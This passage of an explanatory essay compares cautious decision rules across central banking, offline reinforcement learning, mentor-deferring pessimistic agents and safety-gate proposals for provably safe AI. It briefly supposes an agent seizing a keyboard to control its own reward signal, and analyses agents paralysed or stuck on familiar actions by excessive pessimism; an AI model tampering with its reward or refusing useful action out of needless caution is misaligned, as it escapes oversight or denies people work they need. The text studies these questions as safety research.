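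Euro-area inflation peaked above 10 per cent in October 2022 and fell below 3 per cent by the end of 2023, after the ECB raised interest rates sharply. Energy prices also fell in that period, so the drop in inflation alone doesn't show how much the rate increases contributed.

### When the public expects caution

Dupraz and colleagues make the worry about trust more precise. In Brainard's model, what the policymaker acts on doesn't react to the policymaker's habits, but people set prices and wages partly based on what they expect the central bank to do.

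In the earlier example, with x = 3 and a variance of 0.5, the cautious bank sets r to 2 and on average leaves inflation 1 point above target. Suppose people come to expect this and raise their prices by 1 point more. The bank now faces a shock of 4, sets r to 2.67 and on average leaves inflation 1.33 points above target. People keep adjusting until r settles at 3 and inflation at 1.5 points above target. A bank that ignored its uncertainty would also have set r to 3, but would have hit the target on average.

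The caution achieves nothing here because people see the shock coming and know how the bank will respond. It still helps with surprises, because expectations have no time to adjust. Dupraz and colleagues suggest appointing a central banker who worries less about uncertainty than society does, though they accept that this person would overreact to surprises.

Gradualism still has defenders. In *Reserve Bank of India's role in India's growth and navigating global challenges*, the bank's governor, Malhotra (2026), lists Brainard's principle among the bank's guiding ideas, with an exception for persistent inflation. He also accepts that gradual responses can make expectations harder to manage. He puts "robustness over optimality" first among his principles, but explains it as estimating the probabilities and effects of different risks, which is closer to Brainard's method than to worst-case planning.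 With a crisis in West Asia disrupting India's energy supplies, he said the bank was in "wait and watch mode".

After Malhotra invoked Brainard again in Zurich in May, BasisPoint Insight's *Hasn't Central Banking Moved Beyond Brainard?* (2026) objected that markets may read visible caution as tolerance of inflation. It cited a 2024 speech in which Philip Jefferson, vice chair of the Federal Reserve, accepted that uncertainty sometimes calls for a faster and stronger response. The two positions are closer than they sound, because Malhotra had said that the case for looking past the energy shock would end once price rises became widespread. But it is hard to recognise that moment early enough, and a bank that waits for clear evidence that inflation will persist may already have let expectations rise.

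## Offline reinforcement learning: what too much pessimism costs

In *offline reinforcement learning*, an agent learns a policy from a fixed set of records and can't try anything out until its training is over. Unlike a central bank that waits for clearer evidence, it receives no new evidence in the meantime. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) mentions clinical trials, online education and product recommendations as possible uses. Accurate simulators of patients or students are hard to build, and an agent that experimented on real people could harm them, especially early in its training. Learning from records of normal operations avoids that danger, but the records mostly show the results of usual actions, so the agent has little or no evidence about other actions.

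### Why untried actions look too good

One way to judge a new policy from old records is to find the episodes in which the old policy happened to do what the new one would have done. This works for short tasks. But if the old policy chose between two actions at random, only about one episode in a million matches the new policy for 20 steps in a row. Jiang and Xie call this the "curse of horizon".

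Most methods avoid it by learning the value of each action in each state, so that all the episodes passing through a state contribute evidence about it. They apply the update from ordinary Q-learning to every recorded step:

Q(s, a) ← r + γ max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)

The problem comes from the maximum in the update, which is taken over every action available in the next state, including actions never tried there, whose values a neural network has to estimate. Suppose ten untried actions are all worth 0, and the estimates have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the ten estimates then averages about 1.5. The update passes this excess back to the previous action's estimate, and later updates pass it back further. An agent that could act would try the overrated action, get less than it expected and lower its estimate, but an offline agent can't collect the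 data to make that correction.

Actions with only a few trials cause similar trouble. Jiang and Xie illustrate this with a *bandit*, a set of slot machines (called arms) whose average payouts the agent doesn't know. Suppose the records contain 10,000 pulls of an arm that pays out 60 per cent of the time, and two pulls each of 20 arms that pay out 30 per cent of the time. The chance that at least one of the 20 paid out on both pulls is 85 per cent. An agent that picks the arm with the highest observed average would then switch to such an arm and halve its income.

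### Why one well-covered policy is enough

A pessimistic agent compares the lower ends of confidence intervals instead. With intervals that hold for all 21 arms at once with 95 per cent confidence, the interval for the well-tested arm's payout runs from about 0.58 to 0.62. The interval for an arm with two pulls covers the whole range from 0 to 1. The agent therefore stays with the well-tested arm.

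If each interval contains its arm's true expected reward, the agent's choice can't be much worse than any arm with a narrow interval. The agent picks the arm with the highest lower bound, and that arm's expected reward is at least that bound. So compared with choosing the well-tested arm, the agent loses at most the width of that arm's interval, about 0.04. Uncertainty about the other 20 arms doesn't add to this loss.

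Jiang and Xie prove a similar result for tasks with many steps. They pick any policy for comparison and show that, under some technical conditions on the value functions, the pessimistic agent's shortfall is at most a constant times

[ V / (1 − γ) ] × √( C × L / n )

where V is the largest possible total reward, n is the number of recorded steps, and L grows slowly with the number of value functions and policies under consideration. C measures how well the records cover the comparison policy. If that policy spends 10 per cent of its time on an action that makes up 0.1 per cent of the records, C is at least 100, and the agent needs 100 times as many records as it would if C were 1.

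This condition is called *single-policy coverage*, because the records need to cover only one good policy. Without pessimism, C has to be the largest value across all the policies the agent might choose, since the agent could be wrong about any of them. In a task that branches two ways at each of 20 steps, that maximum is at least about a million however people collect the data.

Jiang and Xie describe a similar guarantee for a worst-case planner whose uncertainty set contains every model that fits the records nearly as well as the best one does.

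The guaranteed result is only about as good as the policy that the records cover, so if they contain only a mediocre routine, that result is mediocre too. Repeating the recorded behavior is the status-quo action here, and a pessimistic offline agent retreats to it just as the delivery robot retreated to its depot.

### Penalties, halt states and lowered values

MOPO and MOReL, two of several influential methods from 2020 that use pessimism, train several models on the records and let the agent practise in simulations run by those models. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2026) describes how both methods deliberately make the simulations pessimistic.

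MOPO subtracts a penalty from each simulated reward, which changes the update to

Q(s, a) ← r − λ U(s, a) + γ max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)

where U measures uncertainty about the action and λ sets the strength of the penalty. MOPO based U on the noise that its models predicted. Many later methods use the disagreement among the models instead.

The penalty is a softened form of worst-case planning. Imagine that Nature may choose any model but pays a price, α, for each unit by which its model departs from the planner's estimate. Ni and colleagues show that, for a standard measure of this departure, the worst-case value of the next state is approximately

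average value − variance / (2α)

If the next state is worth 10 or 0 with equal probability, the exact worst case is 4.5 when α is 25 and 2.8 when α is 5. It approaches 0 as α falls.

MOReL is stricter. If the models' predictions for an action differ by more than a set threshold, the simulation sends the agent to a halt state with a large penalty, from which it can't leave. The agent learns to stay where the predictions agree. However, the halt state exists only in the simulation. If the trained agent still ends up in an unfamiliar state where every action would have led to the halt state, its training gives it no reason to prefer one action to another, which is in effect the universal flood case from the delivery robot's table.

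Conservative Q-learning (CQL) works without a model. During training it lowers the estimated values of actions the agent favours and raises those of actions in the records. Some other methods consider only recorded actions. Ni and colleagues prove that this restriction is equivalent to planning for the worst case when every untried action might lead to a permanent trap with the lowest possible reward. If rewards range from −1 to 1 and γ is 0.99, worst-case planning gives every untried action a value of −100.

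Newer methods have outperformed all three. On a standard set of simulated walking and running tasks, CQL averages 61.6 and MOPO 70.3, while VIPO, a pessimistic method from 2025, averages 83.6.

### Stuck on the only arm in the data

Ni and colleagues question whether offline agents need explicit pessimism at all, in a study first posted in December 2025 and later published at the machine-learning conference ICML. They begin with a two-armed bandit. The known arm pays out half the time, and the records contain only pulls of that arm. When they trained a group of models on these records, the models' predictions varied about ten times as much for the other arm as for the known one. The agent then had 100 pulls.

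A large enough penalty keeps the agent on the known arm, however good the other arm is. Suppose the disagreement is 0.03 for the known arm and 0.3 for the other. In a model where the other arm always pays out, pulling it is worth 1 − 0.3λ after the penalty, compared with 0.5 − 0.03λ for the known arm. Once λ exceeds about 1.9, the known arm has the higher value even in this most favourable model. The calculation doesn't use the other arm's real payout. If the known arm paid out only 5 per cent of the time, a λ above about 3.5 would still keep the agent on it. In medicine, the known arm might be a standard treatment that rarely works, and patients would suffer if the agent stayed with it.

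Ni and colleagues instead propose maximising the average result over all the models and giving the agent a memory. The other arm is better in some simulations and worse in others, so the agent learns to try it and then keep whichever arm gives more reward. This is a form of the probing that dual controllers do.

If the agent tries the other arm for ten pulls, it loses 4 payouts on average when that arm pays out 10 per cent of the time and gains about 40 when it pays out 90 per cent of the time. In the experiment, too, the agent without a penalty did slightly worse than the penalised agent when the other arm was worse, and much better when it was better.

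This approach suits the bandit problem because the worst outcome of a pull is no payout. If a single pull of the unknown arm could wreck the machine, the trial might lose far more than 40 payouts, and staying with the known arm could be sensible.

### Doing without the penalty in longer tasks

In tasks with many steps, removing the penalty brings back the overestimated values. NEUBAY, the method that Ni and colleagues developed (the name is short for "neutral Bayesian"), reduces the problem by simulating further ahead. Starting from a recorded situation, the agent acts in one of the models for H steps and values its first action at

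r₁ + γ r₂ + … + γ^(H−1) r_H + γ^H Q

where Q is the estimated value of everything after the simulation stops. The simulated rewards may be wrong, but most of the overestimation is in Q. With γ at 0.99, Q keeps 95 per cent of its weight after 5 steps and only 8 per cent after 256.

Longer simulations give the models' errors more time to build up. To guard against this, NEUBAY stops a simulation early when the models disagree about a step more than they do about any step in the records. In nearly all the 1,000-step tasks, at least a quarter of the simulations still ran for 64 steps or more, and in some tasks for 512 or more.

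MOReL applies a similar test but heavily penalizes failing it, so the agent learns to avoid unfamiliar states and actions. NEUBAY only stops the simulation and uses its value estimate for the remaining return, so it can still rate an unfamiliar action highly.

Cutting simulations short earlier is more cautious only if whatever the agent relies on instead is more reliable than the models. Ni and colleagues tried a cut-off low enough that a tenth of the recorded steps exceeded it, which limited most simulations to ten steps or fewer. The average score on the walking and running tasks fell from 80.1 to 22.5 because the agent again relied heavily on overestimated values.

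### What stronger penalties cost

Ni and colleagues then put penalties back into NEUBAY to measure their effect. D4RL and NeoRL contain records from simulated robots. Their locomotion tasks reward a robot for running or hopping forwards. In Adroit, a robotic hand handles objects, and in AntMaze, a four-legged robot navigates a maze. Random behaviour scores roughly 0, and an expert scores roughly 100.

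| Penalty strength λ | D4RL locomotion (12 datasets) | NeoRL locomotion (9) | Adroit (3) | AntMaze (4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.1 | 64.7 | 42.2 | 43.2 |
| 0.04 | 79.8 | 61.5 | 33.7 | 5.0 |
| 0.2 | 80.4 | 59.8 | 34.2 | 3.2 |
| 1 | 73.1 | 58.3 | 38.1 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 57.4 | 42.5 | 34.1 | 12.0 |

(The Adroit and AntMaze columns leave out tasks on which NEUBAY scored about zero without a penalty.)

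On D4RL locomotion, a small penalty barely changes the average score, while the largest lowers it by more than a quarter. The drop depends on the quality of the records. The largest penalty lowers the average from 115 to 105 when the records mix expert and mediocre behaviour. When they come from robots that moved at random, it lowers the half-cheetah's score from 37.0 to 1.2 and the walker's from 34.1 to 0. This is consistent with the bandit case, since staying close to the records does little harm when they already contain good behaviour.

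In AntMaze, even the mildest penalty ruins the agent's performance, possibly because the robot is rewarded only when it reaches the goal but penalized at every step. Suppose the goal is 200 steps away and worth 1, and γ is 0.99, so the discounted reward is 0.13. If disagreement along the route is average for the records, a penalty of 0.04 per step adds up to 3.5 after discounting. Staying forever in a familiar corner with half the disagreement adds up to a penalty of only 2, so the robot does better by never setting out. Ni and colleagues attribute NEUBAY's failures in the larger mazes, which occur even without a penalty, mainly to poor exploration and the difficulty of modelling contact with the walls.

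The table probably overstates how much penalties hurt performance, because Ni and colleagues tuned NEUBAY's other settings with no penalty and kept those settings when they added one. An agent tuned with the penalty might have performed better.

The bandit also doesn't explain all of NEUBAY's success. The bandit agent did well by exploring after training, which requires memory. But when Ni and colleagues removed NEUBAY's memory, its average score fell only from 80.1 to 75.8 on D4RL locomotion and rose from 64.7 to 66.8 on NeoRL, so the gains from dropping the penalty on these tasks must come mostly from better training. In AntMaze, however, where the robot has to work out the layout as it goes, removing the memory lowered the average from 43.2 to 1.3.

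### Where pessimism still wins

The best pessimistic methods still beat NEUBAY on average. VIPO leads it by 83.6 to 80.1 on D4RL locomotion and by 73.3 to 64.7 on NeoRL. LEQ, another pessimistic method, averages 64.9 across the six AntMaze tasks, compared with about 29 for NEUBAY. NEUBAY has the highest average score on 7 of the 33 datasets, and its lead is statistically significant on 3 of them.

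NEUBAY's results vary with the type of data. It is among the best methods on 5 of 11 datasets with poor behaviour, and on 5 of 7 with mediocre behaviour but reasonably varied coverage. On datasets with mediocre behaviour and narrow coverage, it is among the best on only 3 of 15. Narrow data gives the models little basis for predicting what happens outside it, and averaging over 100 models doesn't help much if none of them is right.

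A penalty can greatly improve NEUBAY's score. On Hopper-medium, a set of records from a moderately skilled one-legged robot, a penalty of 0.2 raises the score from 54.2 to 105.8, close to the 110.8 of the best pessimistic method. A penalty of 0.04 has almost no effect on that dataset, and penalties of 1 and 5 give 74.0 and 64.8. On records from a randomly moving hopper, a penalty of 0.04 raises the score from 24.5 to 48.2. On records of people moving a pen with the Adroit hand, a penalty of 1 raises the score from 20.8 to 35.9.

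On some datasets a moderate penalty nearly doubles the score. But the right strength varies by dataset, and a penalty doesn't help on every narrow dataset. On records from a moderately skilled half-cheetah, NEUBAY scored below the best pessimistic method even without a penalty, and every penalty made it worse.

### Structure and amount

Pessimism can also do harm by being uneven. In *Generalization in offline RL* (July 2026), Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer argue that the structure of pessimism matters more than its amount when an agent faces new situations. In their test, a simulated arm with a shoulder and an elbow must bring its hand to the centre of a circle, and the shoulder can sit anywhere on that circle. The agent trains with the shoulder in four positions, 90 degrees apart, and then faces positions in between. Turning the whole scene doesn't change which movements work, so a good agent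 should act the same way in every position.

The researchers trained a neural network to reproduce action values that they had lowered on purpose. In one version, they lowered the values equally in all four positions. In the other, they lowered them in a way that broke the symmetry between positions. The table gives the average return in new positions, where the maximum return is about 1.

| Largest reduction in value | Symmetric reductions | Asymmetric reductions |
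|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| 0.1 | 0.92 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.23 |

The network handled new positions almost perfectly with symmetric reductions, even when these were ten times the maximum return, but it did worse as asymmetric reductions grew. Weltevrede and colleagues also prove that extremely wide networks can still perform optimally in new situations under symmetric pessimism of any size.

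The proof requires the best action to keep a clear lead over the others after the reductions. That condition excludes the main problem in the bandit, where the penalty makes the better arm look worse. The two studies are compatible because large reductions are harmless if they preserve the ranking of actions, and the penalties in NEUBAY do damage when they reverse it.

How pessimistic an agent is about a situation depends on its data. An agent with records from only one shoulder position will be more pessimistic about the others, although they are equally safe. Weltevrede and colleagues tested this with IQL, another offline method. When the records came from a poor policy, the agent scored 0.32 in new positions. Adding rotated copies of the records raised the score to 0.61, and training the network to give the same output for a scene and its rotated copy raised it to 0.85.

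This remedy is useful where engineers know which situations are equivalent, as they often do for a robot arm. Medical records have no obvious counterpart to a rotation. The experiments also cover only one simple environment, and the researchers call for tests in more complex ones.

### Choosing a penalty without trying it out

In benchmark studies, researchers commonly choose λ by training agents with several values, running them all in the true environment and reporting the best result. Ni and colleagues choose two of NEUBAY's other settings this way, and the studies they compare it with use the same practice. In their results, picking the best of the five penalties separately for each D4RL locomotion dataset would give an average score of 86.8, compared with 80.4 for the best single penalty. Some of that gain is luck, because the best of five noisy scores tends to overstate true performance.

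A hospital or power company that gets only one chance to deploy an agent can't tune it this way, because the trial runs would be the experiments that offline learning is supposed to avoid.

Tuning for benchmark scores also tends to shrink the penalty. On the 12 D4RL locomotion datasets, the best of the five penalty strengths is 0 in six cases and never more than 0.2. Simulated robots can fall over thousands of times without real harm, so a builder who copies these settings is using a penalty chosen where failure was harmless. On NeoRL data from a poorly skilled walker, however, the largest penalty gives the highest score, 53.2 compared with 43.9 without one. A builder can't know in advance whether a large or small penalty will work better on their own dataset.

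Choosing settings from the records alone is hard. Jiang and Xie explain why a natural test, comparing the estimated value of each state with the reward plus the estimated value of the next state, can mislead. Suppose a starting state leads with equal probability to state A, which gives a reward of 10, or state B, which gives 0. With no discounting, the correct values are 5 for the start, 10 for A and 0 for B. The first step then always has a mismatch of 5, because the start's value is an average of two different outcomes, and the second step has none, so the squared mismatches add up to 25. With the incorrect values 5, 7.5 and 2.5, both steps have a mismatch of 2.5 and the squares add up to only 12.5, so the incorrect values score better on the test.

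The known fix is to observe two independent outcomes from the same state, which requires a simulator. Other methods estimate how much of the mismatch is due to chance, but they need further assumptions or have their own settings to tune. Jiang and Xie report a proof that, even with good coverage and the correct value function among the candidates, a feasible amount of data isn't always enough to estimate a policy's value accurately. Ni and colleagues suggest testing agents in the learned models instead. This is practical, but a mistake that all the models share would affect both training and testing.

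### What average scores leave out

All the benchmark scores above are averages, which reveal little about rare disasters. For each locomotion dataset, Ni and colleagues trained six agents and ran each for 20 episodes, or 120 in total. A failure that happens once in 1,000 episodes has an 89 per cent chance of not appearing in any of them.

Failures that do appear lower the score only slightly. When the simulated hopper falls, the episode ends and the robot earns no more reward, but it keeps what it has already earned. A policy that normally scores 110 but falls immediately in one episode out of 20 averages 104.5, so it would rank above a policy that scores 100 every time. If the robot were carrying a patient, most people would prefer the second policy.

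Results also vary widely between training runs, which the averages don't show. On records from a moderately skilled walker, NEUBAY averages 106.4, the best result of any method, with a standard deviation of 23.0. CBOP, a pessimistic method, averages 95.5 with a standard deviation of 0.4. Some of NEUBAY's six agents probably did much worse than CBOP's. A builder who can deploy only one agent might reasonably prefer CBOP.

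Ni and colleagues suggest restoring penalties where safety is critical. Their experiments measure how much the penalties reduce average reward but not how many serious failures they prevent, and a builder needs both figures. NEUBAY leads CBOP by 10.9 points on the walker. If a serious failure subtracted 1,000 points, one extra failure in every 92 episodes would cancel that lead, and 120 episodes are too few to measure such a difference reliably. If it subtracted 100,000 points, one extra failure in about 9,200 episodes would be enough.

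## A pessimistic agent that asks a mentor when it is stuck

An offline agent with too little data about an action can do little except avoid it. If a competent person is available while the agent works, the agent can let that person choose instead. Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter designed a worst-case planner that does this in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*. The agent needs far too much computing power to build, but they proved that if it is pessimistic enough, it probably never causes certain kinds of disaster, including ones its designers couldn't have described. They also proved that it still ends up earning at least as much reward as its *mentor*, the human or trusted policy it defers to.

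### How the agent decides

The agent starts with a possibly infinite list of world models and a degree of belief in each. It updates these beliefs by Bayes' rule as observations come in. At every step, it takes models in order from most to least probable until their combined probability exceeds a fixed number β. These models form its uncertainty set, and it looks for the plan with the best worst-case value over them. Values are discounted averages of reward and range from 0 to 1.

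The agent then either carries out this plan or defers to the mentor. To decide, it picks a world model and a guess about how the mentor behaves, each at random and weighted by its beliefs, and calculates the value of behaving that way in that model. It defers if this value exceeds the worst-case value of its own plan by more than a random positive margin. It also defers whenever its best plan has a worst-case value of zero.

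Suppose the delivery robot sees snow for the first time and considers three models. In model C, waiting counts as an action too.

| Model | Share of belief | Wait | Usual route | New route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Both routes clear | 80% | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| B. New route blocked | 15% | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| C. Any action in snow ends all rewards | 5% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst case with β = 0.9 | | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
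| Worst case with β = 0.99 | | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With β at 0.9, models A and B are enough, and the robot plans to take its usual route. With β at 0.99, it has to include model C, and all its options tie at zero. An ordinary worst-case planner would be stuck here, but this robot asks its mentor. If the mentor sends it along the usual route and it receives a reward, that rules out model C. The shares of A and B then rise to about 84 and 16 per cent, and the robot can take the usual route by itself the next time it snows.

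The less pessimistic robot may also ask. Suppose it expects the mentor to choose the new route. It draws model A 80 per cent of the time, and under that model the new route is worth 0.4 more than the robot's own plan guarantees. If the random margin is spread evenly between 0 and 2, it is below 0.4 20 per cent of the time, so the robot asks 16 per cent of the time.

### Matching the mentor

Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's expected future reward eventually matches or exceeds what the mentor would earn from the same point. They assume that the true world model and the mentor's actual policy are both on the agent's lists.

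The argument is by contradiction. If the mentor's way of acting kept looking better by some fixed amount, the agent would keep deferring with at least some fixed probability. It would then repeatedly see the mentor act for ten steps in a row, or a hundred, and the models in its set would learn to predict those stretches accurately. The worst-case values would reflect any advantage gained within such a stretch, and the agent's own plan would include it. The remaining advantage would therefore have to come after the stretch, however long it was. But discounting makes distant rewards add too little to supply a fixed advantage. With a discount factor of 0.99, everything after the first 349 steps adds less than 0.03 to a plan's value.

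The agent asks less often over time for the same reason. It defers when the mentor seems to offer more than its own plan guarantees, and that gap shrinks until it rarely exceeds the random margin. The theorem shows only that the probability of asking goes to zero. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who commented on Cohen's forum post about the design, summarised this as asking finitely many times, which is a stronger claim. If the probability fell as 1/t, for instance, the expected number of questions would still grow without limit.

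The agent can also outperform its mentor. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between an action with a reward of 1 and one with a reward of ½. The agent eventually chooses the better action more than half the time, whatever the value of β.

However, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) point out in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* that guarantees of this kind compare the agent with the mentor only from the state the agent has reached, so earlier mistakes don't count against it. An agent that has wrecked its only van "matches" the mentor, who couldn't deliver anything without a van either. Protection against such a wreck has to come from the safety theorem.

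### Respecting precedent

The safety theorem concerns any event that has never happened before and that a program could detect from the history of actions and observations, within time and memory limits that the builder sets. For each such event, the agent's list of world models includes one that makes the same predictions as the true model until the event happens, and then predicts zero reward forever.

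Until the event happens, no observation can distinguish the twin from the true model, so the agent's belief in the twin stays at a fixed fraction of its belief in the truth. If its belief in the twin is larger than 1 − β, the uncertainty set must include the twin. Any plan that would cause the event immediately then has a worst-case value of zero. Either the agent prefers another plan, or every plan has a worst-case value of zero and the mentor decides.

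This fails only if the agent's belief in the true model drops so far that the twin falls out of the set. Misleading evidence can do that, but rarely. Under the true model, the chance that belief in it ever falls to 1/k of its starting value is at most 1/k. The probability that the agent never causes the event for the first time is therefore at least

1 − (1 − β) / (c w)

where w is the agent's initial belief in the true model and c is the twin's initial belief as a fraction of w. The product cw is simply the initial belief in the twin.

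The required β can be very close to 1. If w is 0.01 and c is 0.001, a β of 0.99 gives a bound of −999, which guarantees nothing. A 99 per cent guarantee requires a β of 0.9999999. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone for a while first, so that w rises. If w reached 0.5, a β of 0.999995 would be enough. But c doesn't change during that period, because the twin keeps making the same predictions as the truth. Complicated events tend to have a smaller c and so require a higher β.

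The protection also covers only the first time the event happens. Once it has happened and rewards have continued, the twin is refuted, and the agent may cause the event again.

### What the zero-value rule costs

Under the zero-value rule, the agent asks the mentor when it would otherwise be paralysed, so the rule's burden depends on how often the agent asks. Every time step is new in a trivial sense, because the agent has never been at that step before. Suppose the agent places half its belief in the true model and spreads the rest over models in which rewards end for good at a particular step, with half of the remainder on step 1, a sixth on step 2, a twelfth on step 3, and so on. As long as the uncertainty set includes the model in which rewards end now, every plan, including waiting, has a worst-case value of zero.

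Each reward rules out one of these models. With β at 0.99, the agent asks at each of the first 99 steps and then stops. With β at 0.999995, it asks at each of the first 199,999 steps, which would take more than four months at one question a minute, day and night.

The agent stops asking questions in this example because every step brings some reward. If the true reward could be zero, receiving nothing wouldn't refute a model in which rewards had ended. Cohen and Hutter therefore assume that the true reward never falls below some positive minimum. The models in the set eventually predict the results of the agent's actual behaviour accurately, and that behaviour is worth at least the minimum. From then on, some plan always has a positive worst-case value, so the zero-value rule applies only finitely often. The builder chooses the rewards, so a minimum is easy to provide. In his post, Cohen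 notes that without it only the performance results would fail, and the safety theorem would still hold.

However, "finitely often" sets no limit on the number of queries. Cohen thought a more pessimistic agent would need more observations before it started acting, and he wasn't sure how useful the agent would be once β was high enough for people to trust it. Shah worried that it might always defer. The theorem on fading queries rules that out for any β below 1, but an agent that defers for as long as anyone uses it is just as useless.

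Cohen and Hutter expect a 99 per cent pessimistic agent to outperform people, because people often miss patterns that are 99 per cent likely to be real. This is plausible at 99 per cent, but far fewer patterns would meet a 99.9995 per cent threshold.

A lower β might still prevent some serious failures. Cohen imagines an agent with two theories about its reward. One says the reward depends on how satisfied the operators are, and the other says it depends on which keys someone presses on a certain keyboard. An ordinary agent might seize the keyboard to find out which is right. A pessimistic agent with both theories in its set expects little reward from doing so, because the operators would be unhappy. This requires only that the set include the first theory. Cohen thinks a much lower β than the theorem needs would be enough to include it, but he has no proof.

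### Emergencies

The theorem applies to any action the agent takes, including the null action. If the null action would immediately cause an unprecedented disaster, the disaster's twin makes that action worth zero too. The agent therefore has no built-in preference for the status quo, unlike a planner that must do at least as well as a baseline.

The word "immediately" matters when harm builds up slowly. Suppose the agent controls a reservoir that is filling in heavy rain. Each step of waiting is harmless until the last, when it may be too late to act. The builder could instead protect against the event "taking an action that will probably lead to an overflow", but this event is harder to detect, so detecting it may exceed the limits on time and memory or require a higher β.

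Now suppose the reservoir has an emergency gate that nobody has opened since the agent started. Opening it is unprecedented, so its worst-case value is zero. If the reservoir has never overflowed either, both options have a worst-case value of zero and the agent asks the mentor. But if it overflowed last year and the agent still received a small reward, letting it overflow again might have a worst-case value of 0.05. The agent's own plan is then to let it overflow.

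The mentor can still prevent this if the agent asks. Suppose the agent is nearly certain that the mentor would open the gate and that this would be worth 0.8. With the same random margin as before, it asks with a probability of about 37 per cent at each step, so there is roughly a 10 per cent chance that it hasn't asked after five steps. If it has never learned that the mentor would open the gate, it may not ask at all.

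Drills would help. If the mentor opens the gate once on a dry day and rewards continue, the agent no longer has to allow for the possibility that opening it ends all reward. But people can only hold drills for emergencies they anticipate, and the design was meant to cope with events that nobody had anticipated.

### Limits on the number of questions

Cohen and Hutter's results on performance and queries hold only in the limit, with no bound on how long that takes. Cohen and Hutter know of no finite performance bounds for environments as general as theirs, and they provide no practical algorithm. Their approximate version looks ahead until later rewards hardly matter, which takes 459 steps for a discount factor of 0.99 and an error of 0.01. Even with two actions, two observations and two rewards, that means evaluating more than 10⁴¹⁴ possible futures.

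Other researchers get finite bounds by assuming more. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, considers an agent with two actions. One earns a reward of 1 forever, and the other leads to a *trap*, a state from which the agent can never earn anything again. An agent that doesn't know which is which can only guess. Kosoy therefore lets the agent delegate any step to an advisor, who never enters a trap and chooses the best long-term action with at least some small probability.

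Kosoy's agent is cautious about safety but not about reward. It picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by its beliefs, and follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a while. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take the same action under every hypothesis it still considers possible. If not, it delegates to the advisor. It drops hypotheses that become too improbable. Because the advisor only has to be right occasionally, the agent can approach the best possible performance even if the advisor is mediocre.

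If the agent plans 10,000 times further ahead, the bound on its average loss falls to a tenth, and the number of delegations grows about tenfold. But the constants are large. With 100 hypotheses, the bound isn't useful until the agent plans about a trillion steps ahead, even if all the other constants are 1. Kosoy's proof also requires finite numbers of hypotheses, states and actions.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, show that some such restriction is unavoidable. They divide the situations into many sections and make the safe action in each section unrelated to the safe actions in the others, so the agent has to guess in any section where it hasn't asked. Suppose there are 10,000 sections and a million steps, and a wrong action has on average a 1 in 40,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. An agent that asks 1,000 questions leaves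 at least 9,000 sections unexplored and chooses wrongly about 450,000 times. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000, even though its mentor is perfectly safe. In general, an agent whose questions become rare is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case.

The agent does much better if the mentor's policy comes from a known class that is simple enough to learn. It can then act on what it has learned when a situation resembles earlier ones, and ask the mentor when it doesn't. As the task gets longer, both the rate of questions and the extra risk compared with the mentor go to zero.

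Plaut and colleagues extend this to the agent's total reward and count earlier mistakes against it. The number of questions grows quickly as situations become more complex. Ignoring constants, their formula gives about 32,000 questions in a million steps if each situation takes one number to describe, and about 530,000 if each takes ten. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. It also needs a perfect way of measuring how similar two situations are, which nobody has.

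### If the mentor is wrong, slow or absent

All these guarantees depend on the mentor. Cohen and Hutter's theorem excludes events that the mentor causes. The agent tends to ask in unfamiliar situations, where people are also more likely to make mistakes. Plaut, Zhu and Russell suggest that it may be better to avoid an application if no mentor is almost always safe in it.

The agent could also treat the mentor's answer as evidence. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) studies a system that pays for an expert's answers and learns to correct them. Its loss from learning about those answers depends on how many it buys, not on the total number of rounds. But the bound on its total loss still grows over time, so it offers little protection where one error is irreparable.

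A slow mentor causes a different problem. The theory assumes that the mentor acts at the same step the agent defers. In practice the agent has to do something while it waits, usually the null action. Driverless cars' requests for human confirmation, for example, have backed up. A mentor who takes three seconds to answer can't help with the unstable plant that could be left alone for only 1.6 seconds.

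Without a mentor, Cohen and Hutter's agent faces a tie again whenever all its plans are worth zero. It can break the tie arbitrarily, so it may pick the action that causes the disaster. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) gives an agent without a mentor the option of abstaining, which always earns 0. Otherwise, the agent follows an existing policy that earns at most 1 but could lose any amount. The policy works in one familiar situation, and its reward changes only gradually as situations become less familiar.

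If the policy earns 0.5 in the familiar situation and loses at most 0.1 per unit of distance from it, it is safe to use within a distance of 5. Further away, it might help or do terrible harm, and the agent can't find out which by abstaining. Liaw and Plaut's algorithm experiments only within a limited distance and stops where the evidence already shows harm. They prove that if every situation is too far from the familiar one, no algorithm can learn safely, and the best strategy is to abstain forever. Paralysis is the right choice in their model, but only because they assume that abstaining is always safe, which isn't true for a robot in a flooding depot.

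## Safety gates in provably safe AI proposals, and what happens when they block everything

Several proposals for making powerful AI provably safe put a *safety gate* between the AI and the world. The gate tests each action the AI proposes and allows only those it can show are safe enough. If it blocks every action, the system does nothing or switches to a fallback. Safety then depends on that inaction or fallback, which the gate may never have tested.

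### A proof before every action

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of designs with three parts: a world model, a *safety specification* and a *verifier*. The specification defines mathematically which effects of the AI's outputs are acceptable. The verifier searches for a proof that an output meets the specification according to the world model, or for a reliable upper limit on the probability that it doesn't. The AI itself can remain a black box.

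In one example, an AI screens DNA sequences before a laboratory makes them. The world model relates molecular structure to disease, and the specification rejects sequences that someone could use to produce a pathogen or a toxic chemical. The AI has to verify that the risk from each sequence stays below a conservative limit.

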